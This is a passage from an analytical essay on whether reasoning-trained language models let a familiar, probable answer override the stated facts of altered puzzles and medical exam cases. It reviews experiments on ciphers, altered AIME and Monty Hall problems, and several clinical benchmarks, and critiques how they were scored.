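*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) counts recovery from mistakes anywhere in the reasoning and reports results more favourable to reasoning models. On a set of visual puzzles, reasoning models reached the right answer in 23.0 per cent of attempts that contained a detected failure, compared with 8.4 per cent for ordinary models. On LogiQA2, however, which the study classes as a pattern-matching task, ordinary models recovered more often. An altered question looks as if it can be answered by pattern matching but requires step-by-step work, so it is hard to predict which result would apply.

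### How a probable answer can survive the reasoning

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways a reasoning model could stay sensitive to probability. The model still predicts each word of its chain of thought, so the text may drift towards common phrases and conclusions. It may also weigh several lines of reasoning and prefer one that ends in a common answer, because that answer seems more plausible.

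An experiment from July 2024 shows that a language model's tendency to predict probable text can override its own correct steps. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) gave GPT-4 enciphered seven-letter words and told it to decode them one letter at a time before writing the whole word. Some were common words, such as "shrines", and others were nonsense, such as "xcbrouw". If the steps produce S, T, A and Z, the answer should be "STAZ", but a model that favours probable text might write "STAY".

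These are the results for rot-13, with 100 words in each group:

| Letters in the chain | Final word | Common words | Nonsense words |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | Correct | 15 | 7 |
| All correct | Wrong | 1 | 9 |
| At least one wrong | Correct | 55 | 19 |
| At least one wrong | Wrong | 29 | 65 |

GPT-4 decoded every letter correctly in 16 words of each group, but its final answer was right for 70 of the common words and only 26 of the nonsense words. The difference therefore arose when it combined the letters into a word. Part of the reason may be that its faulty chains were closer to the target for common words, which a count of fully correct chains does not show. That cannot explain the nine nonsense words that GPT-4 got wrong after decoding every letter correctly. At a shift of four letters, it gave the wrong final answer for 14 of the 21 nonsense words whose letters it had all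 decoded correctly.

With common words, the same tendency mostly helped, correcting 55 faulty chains and spoiling one. It made more corrections for rot-13 than for the rarer shift of four (55 against 34). Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had partly memorised rot-13 and could get the answer directly from the coded word, without using its own chain.

GPT-4 could follow the procedure, as it was nearly perfect on an equivalent task with numbers instead of letters. Writing out the letters also mattered. When Prabhakar and colleagues told GPT-4 to think of each letter but write an asterisk instead, its accuracy fell to about the level it had without any steps. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends. All three models reasoned because a prompt told them to, so these results do not show what reasoning training would change.

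*TuringSpace* (2026), a test built on interactive CAPTCHA puzzles, provides evidence that models choose between lines of reasoning by plausibility. In 36 attempts, a model reached the correct solution in its reasoning and then rejected it. In 89 per cent of these, the model relied on an assumption about how such puzzles usually work that nothing on the screen supported. In 86 per cent, it also made up an observation. The models may also have misread the pictures, a difficulty that a written medical case would not pose.

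A plausible argument can also mislead a model when it comes from the user. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, added wrong suggestions to probability problems. A wrong answer alone reduced accuracy by 11 per cent of its original level, and a wrong answer with a fallacious justification written by the researchers reduced it by 7 per cent. When the justification came from a model that had made the mistake in an earlier test, the reduction was 34 per cent. Chain-of-thought reasoning gave no clear protection. Models misled this easily by another model's mistaken argument may also be misled by arguments they generate themselves.

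### What o1 changed in 2024

McCoy and colleagues published the first test of their predictions on a reasoning model in October 2024. They ran a preview version of o1 on some of the tasks from their earlier study, including the ciphers on which GPT-4 had done badly. On the ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 47 per cent when the correct answer was very improbable to 92 per cent when it was very probable. The probability of the correct answer also affected o1's accuracy at Pig Latin, swapping articles and reversing lists, although o1 often did much better than the older models.

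In the first tests, task frequency had little apparent effect on o1, which scored nearly the same on the common and rare tasks in each of five pairs. It formed acronyms from first letters with 100 per cent accuracy and from second letters with 99.9 per cent, although GPT-4 had almost always got the second-letter task wrong. Scores this close to the maximum can hide a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder.

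Task frequency still affected o1's accuracy on harder versions of two tasks, sorting and decoding, though easier versions had not shown the effect. When every word in a list began with "i", so that o1 had to compare later letters, it did substantially better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. In decoding, o1 scored similarly on rot-13 and rot-12 for the most probable sentences, but for less probable sentences it did better on rot-13, the more common cipher.

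OpenAI hid o1's chains of thought but disclosed how many tokens they contained. In all four tasks that varied output probability, o1 tended to use more tokens when the correct answer was improbable. It also used far more tokens for the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks than for the common ones, though it was almost equally accurate on both. In the other three pairs of tasks, it used nearly the same number of tokens for the rare and common versions.

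The extra tokens could mean that o1 needed more reasoning to overcome a more probable wrong answer. Dang and colleagues later found a similar pattern in DeepSeek-R1 and two other reasoning models. They collected 64 immediate guesses per question and compared them with the answer the model gave after reasoning. Reasoning chains were 21 to 43 per cent longer for the half of the questions on which the guesses were further from the reasoned answer. In one of the models, they deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the chain had reached an answer. This shortened the remaining reasoning by 31 to 53 per cent and hardly changed accuracy, apparently because rereading the question had prolonged the influence of the first guess.

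The o1 results show that reasoning training can greatly reduce a model's sensitivity to how common a task is while leaving it clearly sensitive to how probable the answer is. They are weaker evidence about altered questions, because none of these tasks changes a familiar question so that its usual answer becomes wrong.

### Well-known problems with a changed condition

Altered puzzles have that missing element, and reasoning models did poorly on them in 2025. In the Chinese text problems of Yan and colleagues, such as one about two cars that drive away from each other, extended reasoning mainly improved scores on the originals. It raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score from 74 to 82 per cent on the originals and from 21 to 24 per cent on the altered versions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 3 points on the originals and lost 2 on the altered versions.

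Yan and colleagues also counted a problem as solved if any of five attempts succeeded, and models still did far worse on the altered versions than on the originals. They conclude that reinforcement learning alone would struggle to fix the error. The analysis by Tsilivis and colleagues gives a reason to expect this, since such training can only amplify correct solutions that the model sometimes produces.

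Jang and colleagues found that long reasoning could even make models less accurate on altered questions. They compared ordinary models with reasoning versions, or the same model with its reasoning mode off and on. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to 34 altered AIME problems and 80 altered puzzles.

| Models compared | AIME, ordinary | AIME, reasoning | Puzzles, ordinary | Puzzles, reasoning |
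|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, mode off and on | 43 | 30 | 68 | 37 |
| Qwen3-235B, mode off and on | 43 | 21 | 65 | 38 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mode off and on | 51 | 47 | 73 | 53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, mode off and on | 52 | 46 | 66 | 66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 40 | 54 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 46 | 42 | 30 | 38 |

This is weaker evidence against reasoning training than it seems. The first four rows compare long and short reasoning in a model that is already trained, because switching a mode on or off doesn't change the model's parameters. Only the last two rows compare differently trained models, and those differences are small and go in both directions. Every model also received an instruction to reason step by step, so none of the rows shows what happens when a model answers immediately.

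The evidence that long chains hurt performance on altered problems is stronger for the Qwen3 models. When Jang and colleagues cut Qwen3-32B's reasoning off after 2,000 tokens, its score on the altered AIME problems rose from 30 to 51 per cent, while its score on the original problems fell from 73 to 29 per cent. The originals need long calculations, and many of the altered versions evidently do not. The researchers also measured whether each paragraph of a chain was closer to the solution to the original problem or to the altered one. In the reasoning models' failed attempts, the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution grew as the chain went on, so longer chains gave the models more opportunity to return to the familiar solution.

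Recognising a famous problem can be enough to make a reasoning model apply the textbook solution to a question that doesn't need it. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested reasoning models on trivial questions worded like well-known paradoxes. The models typically began their reasoning by noting the resemblance to, say, the birthday paradox, then applied its complicated solution. OpenAI's o3 became more accurate when the researchers added more distracting material, perhaps because this made the paradox harder to recognise.

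However, in the 2025 paper *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, familiar wording reduced o3's accuracy on altered puzzles far less than it reduced GPT-4o's. The two models differ in more than their reasoning training, but o3's result shows that familiar wording does not always reduce a reasoning model's accuracy by much.

Models have since become much better at unfamiliar problems. According to ARC Prize, the best models scored under 1 per cent on its ARC-AGI-3 reasoning test in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent in November on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models. However, an unfamiliar problem has no textbook answer that a model could give by mistake, so altered problems remain a separate test.

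Even without extended reasoning, models differed widely in the riddle experiment by Fascendini and colleagues. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered most of the altered riddles literally, while every other model gave answers that assumed a trick more than a third of the time.

Avena and colleagues compared eight recent models with and without chain-of-thought reasoning. Average accuracy was 96 per cent on standard probability exercises and 59 per cent on 20 counterintuitive ones. Reasoning made a larger difference on the counterintuitive exercises, where GPT-5.4 with reasoning scored highest, at 84 per cent.

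One of their problems reverses the answer to the Monty Hall puzzle. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host reveals a sheep behind another, and switching doors doubles the chance of winning the car. In the altered version, the contestant wants one particular sheep, which the host cannot tell from the other, and the host reveals the ordinary one. The host has to reveal the ordinary sheep if the contestant's door hides the special one, but does so only half the time if it hides the car. The odds are therefore 2 to 1 in favour of staying, but several models gave the well-known advice to switch.

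Other tests from 2026 confirm that the weakness persists in some form. *BrainBench* (2026) includes questions in which a nearby destination makes walking seem sensible, although the trip's purpose is to take the car there. Models averaged 40 per cent on this category. In *Beyond Memorization* (2026), which alters classic puzzles about what the characters know, GPT-5 did better when a new story replaced the familiar one, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did better with the familiar story. A familiar setting may therefore mislead stronger models even when it helps weaker ones.

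Models seem to give familiar but wrong answers less often when the text they are given contains all the relevant facts. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme, and replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones. On reasoning questions whose answers changed as a result, all nine models did significantly worse with the invented versions. Yet when they failed, they rarely gave the answer from the real article, so familiarity had helped them reason in some way other than by supplying the answer. However, the invented texts no longer contained the famous names, so they gave a model much less reason to recall the original than an altered question does, which changes only the decisive fact.

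## Reasoning models on professional questions

An ideal test of reasoning training in medicine or law would take two copies of a model, train only one with reinforcement learning on checkable problems, and compare them on altered cases and their originals. Comparisons published so far are less direct. Some switch reasoning on and off in a model that has already had the training, which isolates the effect of writing a chain of thought. Others compare a reasoning model with an ordinary one from the same company or family, and the weakest compare unrelated models. Few use altered cases, so even a well-controlled comparison may show little about answer override.

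### Reasoning switched on and off

*MEDRECT* (Iwase, Okuyama and Iwasawa, 2025) gave models short clinical texts, about half of which contained one wrong sentence. The model had to decide whether there was an error and, if so, identify the sentence and correct it. In one text, a 26-year-old man confuses pink with light blue and has trouble judging how well meat is cooked. His brother has similar difficulties. The doctors test his binocular vision when they should test his colour vision.

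The researchers ran Qwen3-32B with its thinking mode on and off, though the settings for sampling words also differed. On texts based on Japanese licensing exams, the model identified 48.0 per cent of the wrong sentences with thinking off and 72.5 per cent with it on, a gain of 24.5 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 17.5 to 31.7). On a separate English set, the gain was 10.3 points (4.9 to 15.6).

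Thinking helped less with detecting whether a text contained an error. On the Japanese texts, the F1 score, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms, rose from 0.637 to 0.723. A program that flagged every text as containing an error would score 0.713.

To find the wrong sentence in a MedRECT text, a model has to compare each statement with the rest of the case, as it must with an altered case. But in MedRECT the textbook answer is often correct. One text describes a 20-day-old boy with meningitis and gives the cause as the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The reference correction is group B streptococcus, the textbook cause in newborns. A model that restores the textbook version gets full credit, so thinking could raise these scores without making a model more likely to depart from a textbook answer.

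*Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* (Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2 Instant, which answers quickly, with GPT-5.2 Thinking, which reasons for longer, on unaltered exam questions. OpenAI does not disclose the settings behind either mode, so they may differ in other ways too. The 193 questions came from a sample paper for the first part of the membership exam for the UK's Royal Colleges of Physicians. Each mode answered every question three times. Instant was correct on 549 of 579 attempts (94.8 per cent) and Thinking on 563 (97.2 per cent).

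The researchers counted a question as solved by a mode if at least two of the mode's three attempts were right. By this measure, the modes disagreed on seven questions, of which Thinking solved six and Instant one. If the modes were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur one time in eight (*p* = 0.125), so the difference was not statistically significant. But an analysis of individual attempts, which accounted for repeated attempts at the same question, found that the odds of a correct answer were 1.92 times as high for Thinking as for Instant (95 per cent interval 1.14 to 3.24). Thinking was evidently more consistent, but it is unclear whether it could solve more of the questions.

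Two reviewers who did not know which mode produced each answer sorted the errors by type. The table gives the number of wrong attempts, with the number of different questions in brackets.

| Main error | Instant | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts or misreads the question | 9 (3) | 3 (2) |
| Availability: overrates a familiar diagnosis | 7 (3) | 4 (2) |
| Omits a key detail | 3 (1) | 0 |
| Settles on an answer too early | 3 (1) | 0 |
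| Flawed chain of reasoning | 1 (1) | 3 (2) |
| Other | 7 (3) | 6 (5) |
| Total | 30 (12) | 16 (11) |

Instant's errors were concentrated in the first two rows, and it made more errors of both kinds than Thinking did. But Thinking made fewer errors overall, and availability errors made up about the same share of the total in both modes (23 per cent for Instant and 25 per cent for Thinking). Errors that contradicted or misread the question made up 30 per cent of the total for Instant and 19 per cent for Thinking. That difference comes from three questions in one mode and two in the other.

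The definition of an availability error includes a diagnosis that is "likely over-represented in the LLM training data", which is close to the frequency explanation. However, the reviewers had only the model's written explanation and the official answer. They did not count anything in the training data, so using the label means assuming a cause that such a count would be needed to establish.

This exam could not have measured answer override even if there had been many more errors, because its questions were unaltered. The researchers' list of error types includes choosing a diagnosis because the case resembles a textbook pattern, but the reviewers assigned no errors to that type in either mode. In one of Thinking's mistakes, the familiar answer was right. The question asked how a drug had disturbed a patient's electrolytes, the salts in the blood. Thinking identified the correct mechanism,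 dismissed it as "too trivial" and chose a wrong one in two of its three attempts.

### Reasoning models and their relatives

Several developers release ordinary and reasoning versions of the same model that differ in post-training. Warner and colleagues compared such pairs on 19 medical tests with checkable answers. They used each model's win rate, which is the share of the other models it outscores on a test, averaged across the tests. The reasoning version usually did better. For Qwen3 30B-A3B, its win rate was 56 per cent, compared with 53 for the ordinary version, and for Olmo 3.1 32B it was 51 compared with 46. In the Ministral 3 family, however, the reasoning versions did worse on almost all the tests. Warner and colleagues could not determine whether the reasoning training caused the worse results or whether the two versions had learned from very different data.

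Most of those tests consist of ordinary questions. On mARC-QA, which is designed to provoke the familiar answer, DeepSeek-R1 scored only two points higher than DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model from the same family. A gap that small means little, because scores varied by at least as much between Warner and colleagues' own runs of mARC-QA. The score of Grok 4, a reasoning model from xAI, varied by 11 points when they shuffled the answer options and by 2 when they kept the order fixed. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each varied by 5 points with shuffled options, and by 3 and 2 points respectively with the order fixed. A model that reasoned from the patient's facts would choose the same option wherever it appeared, so some of these answers evidently depended on neither the facts nor the familiar case.

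Larger gains appear when the reasoning model is also newer. *Performance of Reasoning and Comparator Large Language Models on Nephrology Multiple-choice Questions* (Kitano, Masaki and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 209 questions that Japanese kidney specialists answer to renew their certification. GPT-5 scored 87.6 per cent, compared with 69.9 per cent for GPT-4o, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.7 per cent, compared with 62.7 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both reasoning models were right and both older models wrong on 25 questions, and the reverse never happened. GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ in much more than reasoning training, so Kitano and colleagues use "reasoning model" only as a description and do not attribute the gains to reasoning.

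Many of the 15 questions that all four models got wrong depended on Japanese guidelines or statistics that differ from the international ones. When asked about risk levels in Japan's 2019 guidelines for high blood pressure, the models named obesity as a major risk factor. It is one under international standards, but the Japanese guidelines do not include it in their risk tiers. When asked about cancer in Japanese dialysis patients, the models relied on general cancer statistics.

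Both reasoning models made these errors, which resemble what the frequency explanation predicts: the more widely published answer displaced the local one. But they are not answer override, because the questions asked about the Japanese rules without stating them, and the models may not have known the rules. Printing the relevant guideline above each question would separate the two causes, because a model that still answered by the international standard would be overriding a stated fact.

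In economics, Akimitsu's irrelevant passages hurt reasoning and ordinary models about equally, but those problems were not altered cases either.

### When the right option disappears

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed the answer options rather than the patient details. They took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard collection of medical exam questions, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 questions, which formed the test. The check matters because exam questions often ask for the best of several reasonable steps, and the second best may be defensible once the best is removed.

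Six models answered both versions between March and April 2025. All of them had instructions to reason step by step.

| Model | Type | Original | Changed | Drop in points | Net questions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 | 6 |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Standard | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Standard | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 | 23 |
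| GPT-4o | Standard | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Standard | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 | 26 |

The two reasoning models lost an average of 12.5 points, and the four standard models lost 33.8. Since the standard models also wrote out their steps, a chain of thought alone does not explain the difference. But the six models come from five companies and differ in size, data and post-training, and the sample is small. The confidence intervals for DeepSeek-R1 (3 to 19 points) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (18 to 39) overlap slightly. The only two models from the same company, o3-mini and GPT-4o, also differ in more than their training to reason.

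The changed questions also keep the same patient, so the textbook answer is still medically right, but it is no longer on the list. A model that would otherwise choose it has to notice that it is missing. If the model picks another listed treatment, it is not giving the textbook answer, so its error must have some other cause.

One possible explanation is that "None of the other answers" is itself an improbable answer. Licensing exams seldom offer this option, so training data probably contains few questions where it is correct. The phrase also wouldn't follow a particular set of symptoms in a case report. A model could identify the right treatment, detect that it is missing from the options, and still not choose "None of the other answers". This is plausible for reasoning models too, since the o1 study found that o1 remained less accurate when the correct output was improbable.

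The scores cannot distinguish better medical reasoning from a greater willingness to choose "none". Suppose a model starts with odds of 50 to 1 against "none" being correct, and its reasoning about the question multiplies the odds in favour by 20. The odds are then still 2.5 to 1 against. If better reasoning multiplied the odds in favour by 200, they would end at 4 to 1 in favour. The model would reach the same odds if its reasoning stayed the same but it started at only 5 to 1 against.

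In Bedi and colleagues' changed questions, "none" is always correct, so a model that always chose it would score 100 per cent. A control would replace one of the wrong options with "none" and leave the right answer in place. If reasoning models also chose "none" more often than other models in the control, their advantage would partly reflect a greater readiness to pick it. If they chose it only when the right answer was missing, the evidence that they reason better would be much stronger.

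Other results also cast doubt on more reasoning as the remedy. Warner and colleagues tested OpenAI's gpt-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Higher effort improved scores on nearly all their medical tests, but one of the two exceptions tested whether models could recognise that "none of the above" was correct. This does not contradict Bedi and colleagues, because the training may already have had its effect at low effort. In *Inverse IFEval*, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B did much worse than the ordinary version when every option was wrong and there was no "none" option. Reasoning models' ability to detect that the right answer is missing may therefore depend on whether the question gives them a way to report it.

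### Revising a judgement

Script concordance tests, which medical educators have used for decades, test more directly how a changed fact should affect a diagnosis. Each item describes a patient and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then adds a new fact and asks how much more or less likely the diagnosis is, or how much more or less appropriate the treatment is. For example, an item could describe a man with unequal pupils and a suspected stroke, then add that he has a glass eye. Because there is no single correct answer, a panel of experts answers the same items, and a test-taker usually gets more credit for answers that more of the panel gave.

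*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, the preprint of a study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, covers 750 such questions from ten collections. According to PCMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, nine of the ten had not been released before, which makes it less likely that models had memorised the questions. The researchers compared four models with 1,070 medical students, 193 resident physicians and 300 attending physicians. GPT-4o scored highest of the models, at 63.6 per cent. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 58.5 per cent, slightly below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models matched or exceeded the students on several exams but did not reach the level of senior residents.

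This is evidence against a simple benefit from reasoning training, since o1-preview did better than GPT-4o on other medical tests. But the comparison covers only two related models, both from 2024, which differ in several ways.

A low score also does not show whether a model changed its judgement too much or too little. Answer override would make the change too small when the new information is important. AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* attributes the models' results to overconfidence. In ICT&health, a health technology magazine, the study's author McCoy (not the McCoy who worked on ciphers) describes models that fail to update their conclusions but also give too much weight to trivial details. A model that treated every new detail as decisive would score badly on this test but might do well on altered cases, where the new detail is decisive.

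McCoy adds that some tuning meant to make models more helpful has increased their overconfidence. If so, post-training could help a model reach correct exam answers while making it worse at judging how much a finding should affect a diagnosis. Researchers could check this in the existing data by comparing the size and direction of the model's revision with the panel's for each item, separately for findings that support a common diagnosis and findings that count against it. The frequency explanation predicts revisions that are too small mainly in the second group.

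### Does a sound explanation rule out pattern matching?

The most favourable evidence for reasoning models comes from real patients. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026), from the *VALID* project at a large public hospital in Johannesburg, tested ten models on the notes, test results and scans of admitted patients. Pairs of specialists agreed on reference diagnoses for 300 cases. A jury of three language models then scored each diagnosis, its explanation and its likely effect on the patient's safety from 1 to 5.

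Each of the ten models had a higher average score than the diagnoses doctors had made on the wards. GPT-5.1, run at high reasoning effort, scored highest. The jury found a serious risk to the patient in 10 to 18 per cent of the models' answers and 22 per cent of the ward diagnoses. Senior specialists re-examined the 20 cases in which the models and the specialist pairs disagreed most. Measured against the seniors' diagnoses, the models averaged 2.93 and the original specialists 2.57. If these models merely repeat common diagnoses, their high scores on such varied and untidy records still need an explanation.

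Bassett and colleagues found that scores for diagnosis and clinical reasoning were closely related, with a rank correlation of 0.85, and never differed by three points or more. They conclude that this "rules out superficial pattern-matching diagnosis".

The conclusion does not follow, because pattern matching would also produce such a correlation. Textbooks explain the cases they present, so a model that recalls "pulmonary embolism" from a familiar set of symptoms can also recall the usual reasons for that diagnosis. Both will be right if the patient has a pulmonary embolism and wrong otherwise. The scores would differ only if a model often reached the right diagnosis for bad reasons, or gave good reasons for the wrong one.

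The scoring method weakens the inference further. Bassett and colleagues write that an explanation had to refer to the relevant patient data and closely match the specialists' reasoning to score well. But by their own description, the jurors received only the model's answer and the reference diagnosis, without the patient's notes or the specialists' reasoning. A juror with only this information can't check whether an explanation fits the patient, and may give a high mark for reasoning mainly because it fits the diagnosis and the diagnosis is right.

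The specialists, who did know the cases, scored one model answer for each of the 300 patients, and their reasoning scores correlated at 0.66 with the jury's. This gives the jury some credibility but doesn't fix the argument, because a specialist would also give good marks to a familiar explanation that happened to be true. Plausible explanations can also accompany wrong diagnoses, as when GPT-5 explained away contradictory findings in the MedEinst study by Chen and colleagues.

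The Johannesburg study provides better evidence that models use the details of a case. The researchers had accidentally supplied the radiologists' reports as images too small to read. When they reran seven models with legible reports, six improved. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score rose from 2.90 to 3.28 and o3's from 3.10 to 3.25, while Claude Opus 4.1's score did not change. The models had the scans both times, so the text of the reports must have influenced their answers.

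Even this does not show what a model does when a report contradicts the familiar diagnosis, since most reports presumably support the diagnosis or narrow it down. Specialists could use the study's records to pick out the patients for whom one finding excluded the most common explanation of the symptoms, and check how often each model gave that explanation anyway. Bassett and colleagues did not vary reasoning effort, but running the same models with low and high effort would show whether reasoning helped in these cases in particular.

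### From checkable answers to advice

Reasoning training relies on problems with an answer key, but no key exists for the advice needed by a patient who describes a symptom or a client who asks whether to sue. Training on checkable problems might teach models habits that also improve such advice, such as going through the facts one by one, or only habits that help with exams.

Some results suggest that the benefits carry over to professional questions. In a 2026 *Science* study by Brodeur and colleagues, o1-preview recommended the next steps in managing five patients. According to TechTarget, it scored 41 percentage points higher than GPT-4. In a second experiment, which used real emergency department records, two physicians judged that o1 did better than GPT-4o and two other physicians, both attendings.

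In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a physician who writes as allenlimd objects that the marking scheme for the management cases awards points for up to 22 items and deducts none for unnecessary or wrong tests. A model can therefore score well by listing everything that might be relevant. Such a scheme would also hide answer override. For the man with the glass eye, a model that gave a long list could earn points for examining the eye and lose none for ordering an urgent stroke scan.

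Warner and colleagues' rankings suggest that skill at questions with checkable answers is an imperfect guide to skill at open-ended work. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first of twelve models on the checkable tests but eighth on the open-ended ones, while GPT-5.2 came fifth on the checkable tests and first on the open-ended ones. Baichuan M3, a medical model based on Qwen3 235B, had a slightly lower win rate than the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B on checkable questions (59.8 against 60.3 per cent) but a higher one on open-ended questions (56.8 against 51.6 per cent). Language models scored the open-ended answers, so some of these differences may reflect the judges' preferences.

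A professional giving advice also tends to start with less information than an exam question provides. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, found that models were good at naming a final diagnosis when they had all the data but struggled at the start of a case. Training on complete cases with one right answer gives a model little practice in deciding what to ask next.

Developers can extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks by having another model judge the answers. Warner and colleagues did this on a small scale, training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a mixture of medical calculations, multiple-choice questions and diagnoses scored by a judge. In their wider tests, they noticed that some newer judges have enough medical knowledge to correct poor reference answers. This helps when the reference is wrong, but in an altered case a judge might "correct"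 the right answer back to the textbook one, and training would then reward answer override.

Faulty questions could have a similar effect. A practising physician who reviewed samples for Warner and colleagues found that many questions in common medical collections could not be answered as written. One begins "Blockers are indicated in", and the physician had to guess that it meant beta-blockers, a group of heart drugs. Another refers to a missing photograph of a patient's nails. If training rewards the expected answers to such questions, it rewards a model for filling in missing details with the usual ones. The beta-blocker question comes from MedMCQA, one of the three collections used in the small training run. The size of the effect depends on the share of faulty questions, which a review of selected samples cannot establish.

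A more suitable training set would mix ordinary cases with altered ones, because a model trained only on altered cases could learn to reject every familiar diagnosis, even when it is correct. Open-ended questions about new cases, scored with penalties for harmful or pointless recommendations, would then show whether the training also improved the model's advice.

### Models released in 2026

The published figures on altered medical questions mostly describe older models. Kim and colleagues' original mARC-QA scores date from around the end of 2024, and Bedi and colleagues tested models in the spring of 2025. The best-known models in MedEinst, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in 2025. Warner and colleagues' rerun of mARC-QA, published in May 2026, includes models as recent as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, both from late 2025, but its mean score covers many small models and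 so doesn't indicate how those two performed.

Newer models did best on two tests outside the professions, Gemini 3.1 Pro on Fascendini and colleagues' altered riddles and GPT-5.4 on Avena and colleagues' counterintuitive probability problems. The newest models would therefore probably also do better than their predecessors on altered medical cases, but these results do not show by how much.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tested models from late 2026 on questions about long medical records. An answer passes only if it is complete and does not contradict the record. On the accuracy part of the test, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 98.9 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 96.7 per cent. If models contradict the record this rarely, one source of wrong answers to altered cases has become much smaller. But a model can state a fact correctly and still reach a conclusion that ignores it. An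 answer about the nursing-home resident could mention his glass eye, agree with everything in his notes, and still recommend a stroke scan.
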